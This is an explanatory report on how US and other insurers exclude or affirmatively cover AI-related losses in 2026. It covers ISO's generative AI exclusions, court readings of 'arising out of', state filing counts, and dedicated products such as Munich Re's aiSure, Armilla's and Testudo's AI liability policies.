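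Berkley's definition of AI is much wider than ISO's. It includes "any machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate "predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions". Credit-scoring models and spam filters easily fit it. The wording closely follows a definition that the OECD, an intergovernmental organization, adopted for public policy, not for deciding insurance claims. National Law Review objects that the people who sell, buy and interpret insurance are not engineers who can tell what happens inside a given system. That is a problem with older software, where it may be unclear whether a program infers its outputs or follows fixed rules. But a business whose agent runs on a large language model could hardly argue that the agent falls outside the definition.

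*AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another insurer's exclusion, which removes claims "in any way involving" the actual or alleged use of generative AI "by the insured". Their law firm, Haynes Boone, says the wording comes from an actual policy. The exclusion can apply to claims with only a very loose connection to AI, but the policyholder must be the one who used it. It would not apply to an accounting firm that a client deceived with forged statements, but Berkley's would.

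| | ISO's CG 40 47 | Berkley | Wording quoted by Dubose and Van Houten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Generative | Almost any system that infers outputs | Generative |
| Whose use of AI | Not limited | Any person or entity | The insured's |
| Link to the loss | "arising out of" | "based upon, arising out of, or attributable to" | "based upon, arising out of, or in any way involving" |
| Includes alleged use | Not stated | Yes | Yes |

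### How courts read "arising out of"

US courts generally read "arising out of" broadly. A common test is whether the injury would have happened "but for" the excluded thing, even if that thing was not the main cause. In *Utica National v. American Indemnity* (2004), the Texas Supreme Court explained that the phrase requires but-for causation, but not necessarily direct or proximate causation, the closer link that negligence law normally requires. Courts in some states read the phrase more narrowly in exclusions. In *McPherson v. Michigan Mutual* (1993), South Carolina's Supreme Court read it as "caused by". Whether an AI exclusion defeats a claim could therefore depend on the state.

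Even the broad reading requires some causal link between the AI and the loss. If a builder uses AI to write its newsletter and one of its walls falls on a passerby, the injury does not arise out of AI. The policyholder normally has to show that a loss fits the insuring agreement, and the insurer then has to prove that an exclusion applies. To prove that an AI exclusion applies, the insurer may need prompts, drafts and logs that only the policyholder or its vendor has.

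Liability insurers usually have to pay for a defense before the facts are established. Many courts compare the claimant's complaint with the policy and require the insurer to defend the suit if any allegation might be covered. A complaint about a faulty drawing may not mention that AI produced the drawing. An insurer relying on ISO's wording might then have to pay for the defense at least until the AI's role becomes clear.

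Courts are especially inclined to read ambiguous wording against the insurer when it appears in an exclusion. But broad wording is not necessarily ambiguous. Berkley's phrase "by any person or entity" covers many situations but has only one sensible meaning. Some courts apply the rule less readily when the policyholder is a large company that negotiated the wording.

A court may also refuse to enforce an exclusion that makes cover illusory by taking away practically everything the policy promised. This will seldom help a business with CG 40 47, because its policy still covers accidents unrelated to AI, such as a visitor slipping on a wet floor. The argument is much stronger for a company whose only service is an AI product. If its E&O policy insures that service but also has Berkley's exclusion for any service "incorporating" AI, the exclusion seems to leave the company with little or no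 cover.

### Three claims under these wordings

Suppose a furniture shop asks an AI tool for an advertising slogan, and a competitor sues because the slogan is nearly identical to its own. Coverage B includes infringement of another's slogan in an advertisement, so the shop's CGL insurer would normally pay for the defense. If CG 40 47 or CG 40 48 were attached, the insurer could refuse and would have a strong case, because the AI wrote the disputed words. If an employee wrote the slogan and AI only supplied the background picture, the shop should still be covered, even under the but-for test. Dated drafts would help prove that the employee wrote the slogan.

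MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* gives a similar example of a five-person marketing shop that uses AI to write advertisements for clients. The AI exclusion may change little for such a firm, because the standard CGL form already excludes most advertising injury by advertising businesses. The firm would need a media liability or E&O policy for that risk whether or not it used AI.

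A construction claim is more likely to depend on how the state's courts read "arising out of". Suppose a building company uses AI to write the plan for a scaffold. The plan understates the load, the site manager approves it, and an independent contractor who follows it is badly hurt when the scaffold collapses. The example uses an independent contractor because workers' compensation insurance, not a CGL policy, normally pays for injuries to a company's own employees. Without an AI exclusion, Coverage A would normally apply to the contractor's suit.

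CG 40 48 would leave this cover in place, but CG 40 47 would probably remove it in a state that uses the but-for test, because a correct plan would have prevented the collapse. Gallagher expects insurers to argue that the exclusion applies even where project staff reviewed and approved the AI's work. In a state that reads the phrase as "caused by", the company could answer that the site manager's careless approval caused the injury. The construction law firm Cohen Seglias also warns, in *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion*, that insurers could deny claims traceable to flawed AI calculations or invented building specifications.

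The link between AI and an injury can also be less direct. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a paper by the law firm Reed Smith and Haven Safety AI, which sells an AI tool for investigating workplace accidents. The paper considers companies that use AI to investigate accidents and plan corrective action. If the AI overlooks a broken guardrail and somebody later falls, the insurer could argue that a correct investigation would have prevented the fall, while the company could argue that the cause was the guardrail, which was already broken before anyone used AI. The insurer's case is weaker here than in the scaffold example.

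Matt Levin, head of research at Trades Coverage, told Rosanes that a contractor could face the exclusion after using AI for a single estimate or design decision if that work "contributes to a later claim". An AI calculation of materials that leaves out half the steel might lead to an injury if nobody notices, whereas an error in the price of timber wouldn't.

The exclusion can also put a contractor in breach of its contracts. Gallagher points out that many project owners assume a standard CGL policy covers injury and property damage broadly, and that contracts seldom mention AI exclusions. A contractor may therefore promise insurance it no longer has and discover the problem only after an accident.

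Suppose a retailer's voice agent tells a caller that a $2,000 sofa costs $1,200. The customer orders it, the retailer demands the full price, and the customer sues for the $800 difference. Like the unauthorized refunds described earlier, this is a purely financial loss, which a CGL policy would not cover even without CG 40 47. An E&O policy might pay if it covers the retailer's sales service, but Berkley's clause on virtual customer service agents would remove that cover. For many ordinary agent errors, a business therefore has more reason to look for an AI exclusion in its E&O policy than in its CGL policy.

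The answer changes if the agent's mistake leads to physical harm. If the voice agent told the caller that an outdoor heater was safe to use inside a tent, and the fumes poisoned the caller, Coverage A could apply, but CG 40 47 could exclude the claim.

### Whether an agent counts as generative AI

ISO defined generative AI by its ability to create content or responses, but an agent can do serious damage through its actions. If an agent opened the wrong valve, a business might argue that the exclusion does not apply because the agent did not generate anything.

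For an agent built on a large language model, the insurer has the better argument. The definition depends on what the system can do, not on what it was doing when the loss occurred, and a language model can create text. Such an agent also acts by producing text or code. To open a valve, for example, it writes a command that other software carries out. The word "responses" also supports the insurer's argument.

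Policyholders can point out that the insurance industry distinguishes between generative and agentic AI. At an August 2026 meeting of an NAIC working group, a speaker defined generative AI as creating new content, and agentic AI as working through steps toward a goal and using tools. Some insurers name autonomous agents in their definitions, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, which summarizes a webinar by the filings-analysis company Insuraviews. A policyholder could argue that ISO would have named them too if it had meant to exclude them. But the NAIC speaker described agentic AI as going "a step further" than generative AI, which suggests that agentic AI adds to generative AI rather than being an alternative to it.

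The definition is less clear for AI that produces no language or images. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated vision system on a production line that lets an entire defective run through. The system labels each part "pass" or "fail". If "pass" counts as a response, almost every trained system is generative, and the word "generative" adds nothing to the exclusion. A court could reasonably decide that a response has to resemble the examples in the definition, and leave injuries from the defective parts covered. The same question would arise for a delivery robot with a trained steering system but no language model. It would not arise under Berkley's definition, which includes "decisions" that affect "physical or virtual environments".

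An ISO exclusion written specifically for agents would settle much of this, but whether ISO was drafting one in July 2026 is unconfirmed. That month ISO announced a general liability revision for 48 jurisdictions, effective October 1. The endorsement it released, CG 24 12, concerns personal and advertising injury, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Circular Tracker* (2026). Verisk's list of planned commercial filings for 2026 includes further exclusions for generative AI but none for agents.

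An exclusion for agents could still be in preparation, and insurers could be discussing it well before it appears in any state filing. Insurers can see draft wordings for general liability and several other lines in Verisk's Forms Incubator. Some of these drafts are meant for future filings, some are still in development, and ISO has no plans to file others.

### The dispute over breadth

Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO forms, told Insurance Journal that without exclusions, underwriters "might just walk away from the risk". This is a reasonable argument for having the option. An insurer that is willing to cover a roofing company's ladders and vans, but cannot estimate the risk from its AI design software, can use CG 40 47 to keep the customer, and the company loses only part of its cover. Lyons also considers the insurers' concern genuine, because AI can turn one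 mistake into thousands of identical claims and insurers have little loss history to price from.

Lam's argument is less convincing when an insurer adds the exclusion to the policy of a customer it would have accepted anyway. The customer then loses cover and may get nothing in return. Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage found no standalone product from admitted insurers to replace the cover contractors lose. By contrast, businesses could already buy separate cyber insurance when ISO excluded cyber risks from standard CGL policies.

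Policyholder lawyers mostly object that the exclusions remove too much coverage. Dubose and Van Houten argue that generative AI is now so common that it can easily be "involved" somewhere in the events behind a claim. Under the wording they quote, using an AI tool to summarize one email during a two-year consulting project might be enough to trigger the exclusion. These lawyers earn their living from coverage disputes, but their reading of "in any way involving" is a natural one. Some state regulators have rejected AI exclusions for reasons including overly broad wording, missing or inadequate definitions of generative AI, and conflicts with new state AI laws, according to the Insuraviews presenters.

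Insurers could meet their main concern with narrower wording. CG 40 48, for example, already leaves physical injury covered. The Insuraviews presenters expect some insurers to keep blanket exclusions while others restore cover for AI use that the customer has disclosed and can audit. Dubose and Van Houten advise companies to negotiate before they sign or renew, as does Lowenstein's *Policyholders Should Negotiate to Limit AI Exclusions at Renewal*. A buyer might ask for "caused by" instead of "in any way involving", or for an exception where an employee reviewed the AI's output. Large customers will find this easier, since the result can depend on how much the insurer values the account, as Dubose and Van Houten acknowledge.

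No court ruling has yet shown how judges will treat these exclusions. Alana McMullin of the law firm Lathrop GPM told Insurance Journal in July 2026 that there was no bellwether case yet, and Lyons still refers to "coming coverage fights" in the magazine's December 7 issue. McMullin expects the first disputes to involve D&O and E&O policies, because many AI lawsuits concern what companies told shareholders about their AI. If she is right, courts may interpret exclusions like Berkley's before ISO's.

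## How widely the exclusions are used

An AI exclusion goes through four stages before it costs a business money. An insurer files the form with a state, the state approves it or lets it take effect, the insurer attaches it to a customer's policy, and the insurer later refuses a claim because of it. News reports often merge these stages. For example, *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, a September 2026 article by Rosanes, bases its headline on a count of state filing records. Several counts of filings and approvals exist, but nobody has published a count of policies that carry the exclusions, and there is hardly any public information about refused claims.

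### From ISO's filing to state approvals

ISO published its generative AI forms in July 2025 and filed them in many states, with a proposed start date of January 1, 2026. Insurers began filing to use them a month later, according to a Trades Coverage review of state filings described by Rosanes. ISO's filing also contained an exclusion for punitive damages, an updated war exclusion and a form on outside funding of lawsuits (PropertyCasualty360, 2025). An insurer that adopted the whole package may have mainly wanted the war exclusion.

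The filings drew little notice outside the industry until November 23, 2025, when the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities. AIG had told the Illinois regulator that generative AI was a "wide-ranging technology" and that claims would probably become more likely over time. But it told the newspaper that it "has no plans to implement" the exclusions "at this time", according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks*. CSIS repeated AIG's statement in its 2026 paper. AIG therefore counts as an insurer that has filed, but it may never have sold a policy with the exclusion.

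ISO's forms became available on January 1, and monthly filings peaked at 413 in February. On April 23 The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests to exclude AI-related damages. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers were among the groups that had applied, and Florida, Connecticut and Maryland had approved the most requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*.

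### Why the counts differ

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Information, as reported by PYMNTS | Requests from units of large insurers, to April 2026 | More than 80% approved |
| Insuraviews, as reported by Big "I" | Generative AI exclusions filed from January 1 to April 21, 2026 | Over 41% approved, under 1% refused |
| CSIS | Insurers that filed AI exclusions in 2026 | More than 60 |
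| Trades Coverage, as reported by Rosanes | State-level records to July 31, 2026 | 4,078, of which 2,369 in force |

The two approval rates can both be right. In Insuraviews' data, states had approved about 41 percent of filings and refused less than 1 percent, which leaves some 58 percent with neither result. Those probably include filings still under review, filings the insurer had withdrawn, and filings in states that don't formally approve a form before its use. States approved about 98 percent of the filings they decided. The Information looked at units of large insurers, which may have filed earlier and had longer to get an answer. States did not necessarily refuse the other 20 percent of requests in its figure, and neither PYMNTS nor CSIS gives the number of requests behind it.

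CSIS counted companies, which makes the exclusions look more evenly spread than they are. The Insuraviews presenters said seven insurers made over 60 percent of the generative AI filings, and Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28 percent. CSIS doesn't specify whether it counted two subsidiaries of the same group as one insurer or two.

Trades Coverage's total is the largest because it counts state-level records. Each record appears to be one exclusion in one state, so an insurer that files the same form in 40 states would create at least 40 records, and possibly more if it files the form for several kinds of policy. The total averages about 82 records for each of the 49 states and the District of Columbia. "In force" can only mean that the insurer is now allowed to use the form in that state, because state filings don't show which customers' policies include it.

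Almost all of the records (3,955) concern policies that contractors and small businesses commonly buy, including general liability, umbrella, package and E&O policies. Rosanes gives no separate figure for E&O, where most claims over an AI agent's purely financial mistakes would fall. Insuraviews found that about 40 percent of generative AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies. A large total is therefore a poor guide to how many businesses could lose cover when an AI agent issues a wrong refund or gives a client a bad answer.

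The counts also miss some exclusions. Trades Coverage used SERFF, the electronic system most states use to receive filings, and Florida's separate system. Neither would show the wording of surplus-lines policies, and Big "I" reported that some surplus-lines insurers were using AI exclusions before ISO's forms took effect. Insurers can also let ISO file for them in many states, so some may be able to use the forms without appearing in the data by name.

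The sources also disagree about the number of states. LaPorte (2026), in *Who's left holding the risk when insurers drop AI liability coverage?*, wrote on July 1 that insurers in all 50 states had won approval. A month later, Trades Coverage found no record in Minnesota. Its finding is more specific, and it identifies the databases it used, so 49 states is the safer figure.

The CSIS paper contains a second "80 percent" that is easy to confuse with the approval rate. It comes from a grid, reproduced from the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy. Of the 112 combinations, 13 are marked as available, nine as limited and 90, or roughly 80 percent, as excluded. The grid shows how narrow each policy is, but not how many policies have an AI exclusion. It dates from October 2025, before ISO's forms took effect,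 and many of the gaps are ordinary limits on coverage, such as a cyber policy not paying for bodily injury.

Most of the organizations that counted the filings have a commercial or policy interest in the results. Trades Coverage sells insurance to contractors, who are more likely to seek new cover if they think they have lost their existing cover. Insuraviews sells filing data, mainly to insurers. CSIS wants federal action to make AI insurable, and a widespread retreat by insurers supports its case. The filings are public records, though, so a rival could check the totals. A larger risk than bias is that readers will mistake these counts of filings for counts of policies.

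### What state regulators review

When a state approves an exclusion, it accepts the wording as lawful and clear enough to use in a policy, but doesn't decide that businesses should go without AI cover. CSIS explains that state regulators monitor insurers' solvency and protect consumers, but generally don't direct which risks insurers take on.

The Insuraviews presenters listed several reasons why states had rejected AI exclusions. Besides the vague definitions and excessive breadth described in the previous section, regulators objected to wording that would free the insurer from its duty to defend the customer, which they often regard as overreach. Under such a clause, a business that had done nothing wrong could still have to pay its own lawyers to prove it.

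One of the presenters said that regulators normally refuse new exclusions much more often than they refused these. In her view, regulators were treating these as "a standard risk management tool rather than a restriction of coverage". Many insurers also copied ISO's definition or stayed close to it, so a regulator who had accepted it from one insurer had little reason to reject it from the next.

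Filing procedures also keep the number of refusals low. In some states a form counts as approved if the regulator doesn't reject it within a set time. If a regulator objects to the wording, the insurer can usually amend or withdraw it, so the filing isn't recorded as a refusal. Regulators also tend to give insurers more freedom with business customers than with households.

The low refusal rate may not last. Insuraviews' data ended in April, and its presenters did not rule out regulators demanding more specific wording later.

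### How many policies carry an exclusion

Carrier Management reported in July 2026 that Joe Lam of Verisk did not know how many insurers were adopting ISO's forms. The lawyer Alana McMullin told the publication that the number might not be known until renewals came in. She expected insurers to adopt some version of an AI exclusion quickly, but said they were "still evaluating their options in real time".

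An insurer may get a form approved and never use it. Big "I" describes filing as a way for insurers to keep a "back-pocket tool", which underwriters may apply only to customers they consider high-risk. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 business customers and approval to use CG 40 47. It could attach the form to all of their policies, to those of 300 software companies, or to none, and the state filing data would be the same.

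Some policies do exclude AI risks. The wording that Haynes Boone quotes came from an actual policy, and Gallagher says exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies, according to Insurance News' *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*. Insurers can also reduce cover less visibly. Fenwick advises businesses renewing in 2026 to look for an obvious AI exclusion and also for changes to definitions, the basic policy form and application questions. A count of exclusions would miss some of those changes even if every insurer published its policies.

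Other published figures don't measure current use. George Lewin-Smith, co-founder of Testudo, predicted in 2025 that 95 percent of insurers would "immediately employ" ISO's exclusions. Testudo would benefit from wide adoption because it sells cover to replace what the exclusions remove, and AIG's decision to hold its form in reserve already counts against the prediction. PYMNTS cites a law firm's estimate that ISO forms underpin about 82 percent of US property and casualty policies, which roughly indicates how widely an ISO exclusion could spread.

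More warnings appeared in the autumn, but no figures on how widely the exclusions were used. On October 21, *AI exclusions are spreading through commercial policies* (Recamara, 2026) reported that brokers were urging businesses to check whether their cover still applied to AI. In November, Erin Kenneally argued that many companies had lost AI cover without knowing it, as reported in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). This is her opinion, and she has a commercial interest in it because her company, DLTASKOP, aims to supply underwriters with evidence for pricing AI risk.

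Evidence also suggests that most policies had not changed by mid-2026. Although CSIS described a retreat, it wrote that people generally agree that today's corporate policies cover AI, and that exclusions could become the norm in the next round of renewals. RAND's finding in September that silent insurers were the largest group also supports this.

The January 1, 2027 renewals should reveal more about how widely the exclusions are used, because many corporate policies run for the calendar year. A business that renewed on January 1, 2026 did so on the first day ISO's forms were available, before many states had approved its insurer's filing. Its January 2027 renewal may be the first with a real chance of including an exclusion.

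### Resistance from brokers and customers

The most prominent objection has come from Marsh, one of the world's largest insurance brokers. On October 15, 2026, its chief executive, John Doyle, told investors that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He wanted a more nuanced approach and a better understanding of how AI losses might accumulate. He also said that Marsh, which has to place its clients' business with insurers, was "not trying to poke insurers".

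Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's risk business, gave a more specific reason. He said that where AI is a new version of an existing risk, it will be "impossible to unbundle it from the causal pathways" that lead to a loss. This is close to the policyholder lawyers' objection that AI may be involved in almost any claim. Studer treated risks that expose flaws in existing insurance products separately, and saw room to adapt those products. His view leaves space for new AI policies, which Marsh could also sell.

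Brokers have their own reason to dislike surprise exclusions, since a client whose claim fails may sue the broker for not mentioning the change. Big "I" tells agents to compare every unfamiliar or newly dated form with the previous version and to alert customers to any loss of cover. These alerts matter most to small firms. Large construction companies employ risk managers who follow the filings, but a small contractor usually relies on its broker, as Trades Coverage points out.

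Competition may limit the exclusions more than argument does. McMullin expects some insurers to hesitate to add aggressive exclusions, because they make a policy less attractive, and others to cover the AI risk and charge for it. She thinks customers may have the most influence over how far the exclusions spread, through what they buy and negotiate. Customers are in a fairly good position to use that influence, since Big "I" described the market in 2026 as softening, meaning that insurers were competing harder for business.

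Contractors have a particular reason to switch insurers, because the exclusion can put them in breach of their contracts. If two insurers quote similar prices and only one attaches CG 40 47, a contractor that bids for public work is better off with the one that doesn't. An insurer that loses enough customers this way may decide not to use the exclusion.

Competition helps customers less if every insurer adds the exclusion at about the same time or if reinsurers insist on it, and it does little for customers who never notice the change. Some customers who can't find the cover they want will turn to surplus lines. In *AI should inform underwriting decisions, not make them*, Sellers (2026) reported in November that the US head of the specialist insurer CFC thought AI and the limits of state regulation were pushing more risk into that market, and that brokers wanted clear answers on AI cover.

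### London, Europe and Australia

No comparable count exists outside the United States. Insurers in Britain, the European Union and Australia generally don't need a regulator's approval for the wording of business policies, so there is no public file to search. The evidence there comes from individual companies and lawyers.

The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that run Lloyd's syndicates, surveyed 144 market participants in mid-2025. CSIS quotes the association's warning that most of the answers rested on "views and opinions rather than data", partly because insurers often didn't know whether a customer used AI. An underwriter who doesn't know this can't easily limit an exclusion to the riskiest users, so the choice is more often between excluding everyone and excluding nobody. CFC, which is based in London, instead wrote explicit AI cover into seven of its product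 lines in June 2026.

Chubb's US units sought permission to exclude AI, while its guide for UK buyers treats AI as part of existing risks. The two positions are compatible if Chubb wants the exclusion only for certain customers, or only in general liability policies. Chubb still advises buyers in the guide to check their policy wordings for "exclusion drift" before they renew.

Insurers can also avoid AI risk by turning the business away, which a count of exclusions would not show. Dennis Bertram, head of European cyber insurance at Mosaic, told the Financial Times that insurers increasingly see AI outputs as too uncertain to insure. Mosaic covers some AI-enhanced software but has declined to insure risks from large language models such as the one behind ChatGPT.

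In Australia, Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co told Insurance News that the industry was moving "from discussion to implementation". He said the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers intended to adopt AI exclusions. ISO's wordings also have influence in Australia, but Smith gave no figures for their use there.

### Refused claims

Very little is known about claims that insurers have refused under an AI exclusion. Doyle said in October that there had been "very limited claim activity to date" for AI risks in general.

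Timing explains much of this. If an insurer added CG 40 47 to an occurrence policy at a July 1, 2026 renewal, the exclusion applies only to injuries from that date on, and someone hurt in October might not sue until 2028. Refusals should come sooner under claims-made policies such as E&O, where a new exclusion can also apply to earlier mistakes.

Refusals are also private, so the public learns of one only if the customer sues or talks to a reporter. A business that has lost $30,000 may decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the cost, and one that has read the exclusion may not submit a claim. The lack of known refusals is therefore weak evidence that the exclusions are harmless.

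## What dedicated AI policies cover and when they pay

A business whose policy excludes AI, or that doubts a policy that doesn't mention AI would pay in a dispute, can buy affirmative cover, which names AI losses. These products differ most in what triggers a payment. A performance policy pays when a model makes more errors than the insurer and the buyer agreed to allow. An AI liability policy pays when someone else claims compensation for harm from an AI error. Some insurers have instead added AI wording to their ordinary policies, which still pay under their usual conditions. An agent's mistake can trigger one of these products but not the others. Insurers rarely publish the full wording, so most of the public detail comes from product pages, announcements and brokers.

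### Performance policies

Munich Re has sold aiSure, its performance cover, since 2018, when it insured a fraud-detection model. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, aiSure is open to any statistical machine-learning model, including generative AI, and can pay even if nobody is legally liable. CSIS explains that the insurer and the buyer agree on a target accuracy or error rate, and the policy pays when the model misses it.

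When a buyer applies, Munich Re first reviews how the buyer built the model and what might go wrong, such as unrepresentative training data or poor monitoring. It then uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to underperform. Emerj reports that Munich Re calculates the probability distribution of the chosen measure, meaning how much it tends to vary, and uses this to set the guaranteed threshold.

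A small change in the threshold can greatly change how often a policy is triggered. Suppose a model's yearly error rate follows a bell curve with an average of 1.5 percent and a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points. With a threshold of 2 percent, ordinary variation alone would trigger the policy about one year in 44. With a threshold of 1.75 percent, it would do so about one year in six. A buyer that wants the lower threshold should expect to pay much more for it.

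A model can also get worse after the insurer has assessed it. Munich Re's slides for a Casualty Actuarial Society (2023) event describe two ways this happens. The inputs can change, as when a fraud model trained on card payments starts to receive mostly bank transfers. The right answer for the same input can also change, as when criminals learn to make payments that used to be typical of honest customers.

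Suppose a company insures an agent that decides refund requests. The policy has a retention of $100,000 and covers $40 for each error above an agreed rate of 2 percent. Over a year the agent makes a million decisions and gets 35,000 of them wrong, a rate of 3.5 percent. The agreed rate allows 20,000 errors, so the other 15,000 count toward the claim, at a total of $600,000. After the retention, the insurer pays $500,000.

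The company still bears most of the loss. If each of the 35,000 errors really cost $40, the total was $1.4 million, and the insurer paid about 36 percent of it. The retention equals the loss from 2,500 errors, so the insurer starts paying at an error rate of 2.25 percent, not 2 percent.

The contract also has to specify how many decisions to check, who checks them and what counts as an error. If the company reviews all million decisions, chance hardly affects the measured error rate. If it reviews a random sample of 200 and finds seven errors, the measured rate is again 3.5 percent, but an agent with a true rate of 2 percent would produce seven or more errors in about 11 percent of such samples.

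Some AI systems' outputs are easier to check than others. One aiSure customer, TWAICE, uses AI to estimate the health of electric-car batteries without manual testing (Carrier Management, 2022). An engineer can check the estimate by testing the battery. An AI support agent's answers are harder to grade because two reviewers may disagree about whether an answer was misleading or merely incomplete.

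#### Who receives the money

Munich Re sells aiSure in several versions. In the version for AI vendors, the vendor guarantees its product's performance to a customer, compensates the customer if the product falls short, and recovers the money from Munich Re. This can give the customer much more than the standard vendor contracts described earlier. It also helps the vendor make sales, which Munich Re presents as a main benefit.

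In February 2026, the insurer Mosaic began offering aiSure to AI developers and vendors, with cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars. Mosaic underwrites and markets the product, according to Mixides (2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Dennis Bertram, the Mosaic underwriter who called AI outputs too uncertain to insure, now heads its AI underwriting. He told The Royal Gazette that the threshold depends on the specific model and on the guarantee the vendor has given its customer. His earlier view is compatible with offering this cover, because an insurer can measure whether a vendor missed a defined target without predicting everything a chatbot might say.

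Another version covers a business's own losses from AI that it built or bought. Munich Re's example for its *aiSelf* policy is a bank that replaces its property valuers with a model. Munich Re reviews the model and pays the bank's losses if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This test is less exact than an error rate, because the bank and the insurer have to agree on what a competent valuer would have said about a house that no valuer visited.

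Munich Re also offers liability cover for discrimination and intellectual property claims under the aiSure name. That cover requires a lawsuit or an allegation, so not every aiSure policy pays for a missed target alone.

Munich Re describes its AI insurance as suited to frequent, small losses. An error-rate trigger works well for an agent that gives thousands of customers slightly wrong refunds, but badly for one that deletes a production database once, because one disastrous action in a million barely changes the error rate. Munich Re can also insure a stricter guarantee. In one of its examples, a vendor promises to catch every fraudulent transaction and is insured for each one it misses. But a business would have to negotiate such a guarantee for its agent's worst possible actions, and an insurer would want good evidence that those actions were very rare.

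### Armilla's liability policy

Armilla launched its AI liability policy in April 2025 and raised the maximum limit to $25 million per organization in January 2026. Armilla is a Lloyd's coverholder, and CSIS names Chaucer and Axis Capital as the syndicates behind its policy.

Armilla AI (2026) lists six kinds of loss:

- other people's financial losses from AI errors, including hallucination (false output that a model presents as fact)
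- claims over harmful outputs, such as defamation
- claims over an agent's wrong decisions, improper use of tools or "escalation errors"
- claims and investigations over data that leaked through AI outputs without a break-in
- damage to other people's property
- investigations under AI laws, including fines where the law allows insurance to pay them

The third item most closely matches the mistakes AI agents make. Improper use of tools would include a scheduling agent cancelling a client's bookings when it should only have moved one. An escalation error presumably means that an agent kept handling a case it should have passed to a person.

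Armilla assesses the buyer's AI before selling a policy. Chief executive Karthik Ramakrishnan described the assessment to American Banker (*Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings*) as a "non-intrusive, external evaluation" of the model's reliability and the company's governance. Armilla says each policy includes independent certification of the AI system and a risk report.

If the software company whose support agent wrongly told a client that an update would preserve old records had an ordinary E&O policy, the insurer could dispute whether the answer was part of the company's "professional services". Armilla lists inaccurate AI output as a cause of loss, which removes much of that argument. Armilla also says its policy responds before traditional policies. If the client's claim came to $700,000, the company could collect from Armilla first and keep its E&O limit for other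 claims that year.

Armilla calls the policy "all risks". In property insurance, that phrase normally means the insurer covers any cause of loss it hasn't excluded. Policies of this kind always have exclusions, and Armilla's announcement doesn't list them, so a buyer can't tell from the label how much the policy covers.

#### The joint product with Chaucer

When an incident involves both a cyberattack and an AI error, two insurers can dispute which of them should pay. In February 2026 Chaucer and Armilla launched a joint product, Vanguard AI, that sets out in advance which policy covers which losses. Araullo (2026) reports in *Chaucer, Armilla bet big on standalone AI coverage* that Chaucer's policy responds first to losses from breaches, ransomware and outages, and to claims over technology services. Armilla's separate policy handles AI liability. The limits are $25 million or more for AI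 liability and $10 million for cyber losses.

Suppose an attacker breaks into a payroll company's systems and alters the instructions of its AI agent, which then gives clients wrong tax advice. Restoring the systems costs $900,000, and the clients claim $1.6 million for the advice. Under the joint product, Chaucer would probably pay for the restoration. It is less clear which insurer would pay the clients' claims, because they concern both a technology service, which points to Chaucer, and the behavior of an AI system, which points to Armilla. The allocation rules are supposed to settle this, but they are not public.

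The arrangement also helps the customer because Chaucer is one of the syndicates behind Armilla's policy. Chaucer may bear part of the loss under either the cyber policy or the AI policy, so it has less reason than an unrelated cyber insurer to dispute how the loss is divided between them.

### Testudo's policy for users of generative AI

Testudo, another Lloyd's coverholder, began selling a generative AI liability policy to US companies in January 2026. Insurance Insider US's *Testudo launches AI-focused GL cover backed by Lloyd’s* reported a maximum limit of $8.5 million at launch. Atrium and QBE then joined Apollo in insuring the risk, which raised the limit to $9.25 million.

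Testudo's application requires much less than Armilla's. Its chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told Ross (2026) that the company can quote a price within an hour from broad facts about the customer's business, who supplies its AI model and how it uses the model. Big "I" reported before the launch that Testudo would not require invasive audits. The policy is therefore quick to buy, but a careful company may pay much the same as a careless competitor that uses the same model for the same task. Testudo also uses its own records of AI lawsuits to decide which risks to insure.

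Founder Shield, the broker that distributes the policy, explains its main terms in *Generative AI Liability Insurance*. The policy covers claims by third parties for financial loss from faulty AI output, infringement or defamation, disclosure of private data, bodily injury and property damage. It is a "claims-made-and-reported" policy, so a claim must be both made against the customer and reported to the insurer during the policy period. If its policy ends on December 31, a company that receives a demand on December 20 could lose its cover by waiting until mid-January to tell the insurer, unless the wording allows extra time.

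Testudo's policy includes a duty to defend, but defense costs reduce the limit. With a $2 million limit and $600,000 in legal costs, only $1.4 million would remain for a settlement or judgment. Under a standard CGL policy, the insurer normally pays for the defense on top of the limit. A company replacing CGL cover that it lost to CG 40 47 should therefore compare how the two policies treat defense costs, as well as their limits.

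Founder Shield's examples include an airline chatbot that invents a refund policy, much like the one in Moffatt's case. The insurance would apply if a passenger brought a claim. Like an E&O policy, it would pay nothing if the airline honored the chatbot's promise and no passenger made a claim.

The covered losses all depend on AI "outputs", so Testudo's policy, like ISO's exclusion, leaves open whether an agent's actions count as outputs. If courts treat a command to cancel an order as AI output under both, Testudo's cover should fill the gap the exclusion leaves, as the company told American Banker it intended.

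It is less clear whether the policy covers discrimination. Before the launch, American Banker included discrimination and patent lawsuits among the covered claims, but Founder Shield's list has neither. A lender that uses generative AI to assess borrowers would need to check the policy's wording.

#### Users and vendors

Testudo's policy is for US companies with revenue up to $10 billion that use generative AI in their work. It excludes companies that sell AI products, and it does not cover standard cyberattacks or intentional misuse. Big "I" reported that Testudo would not insure developers and vendors that modify a general model to make a specific application.

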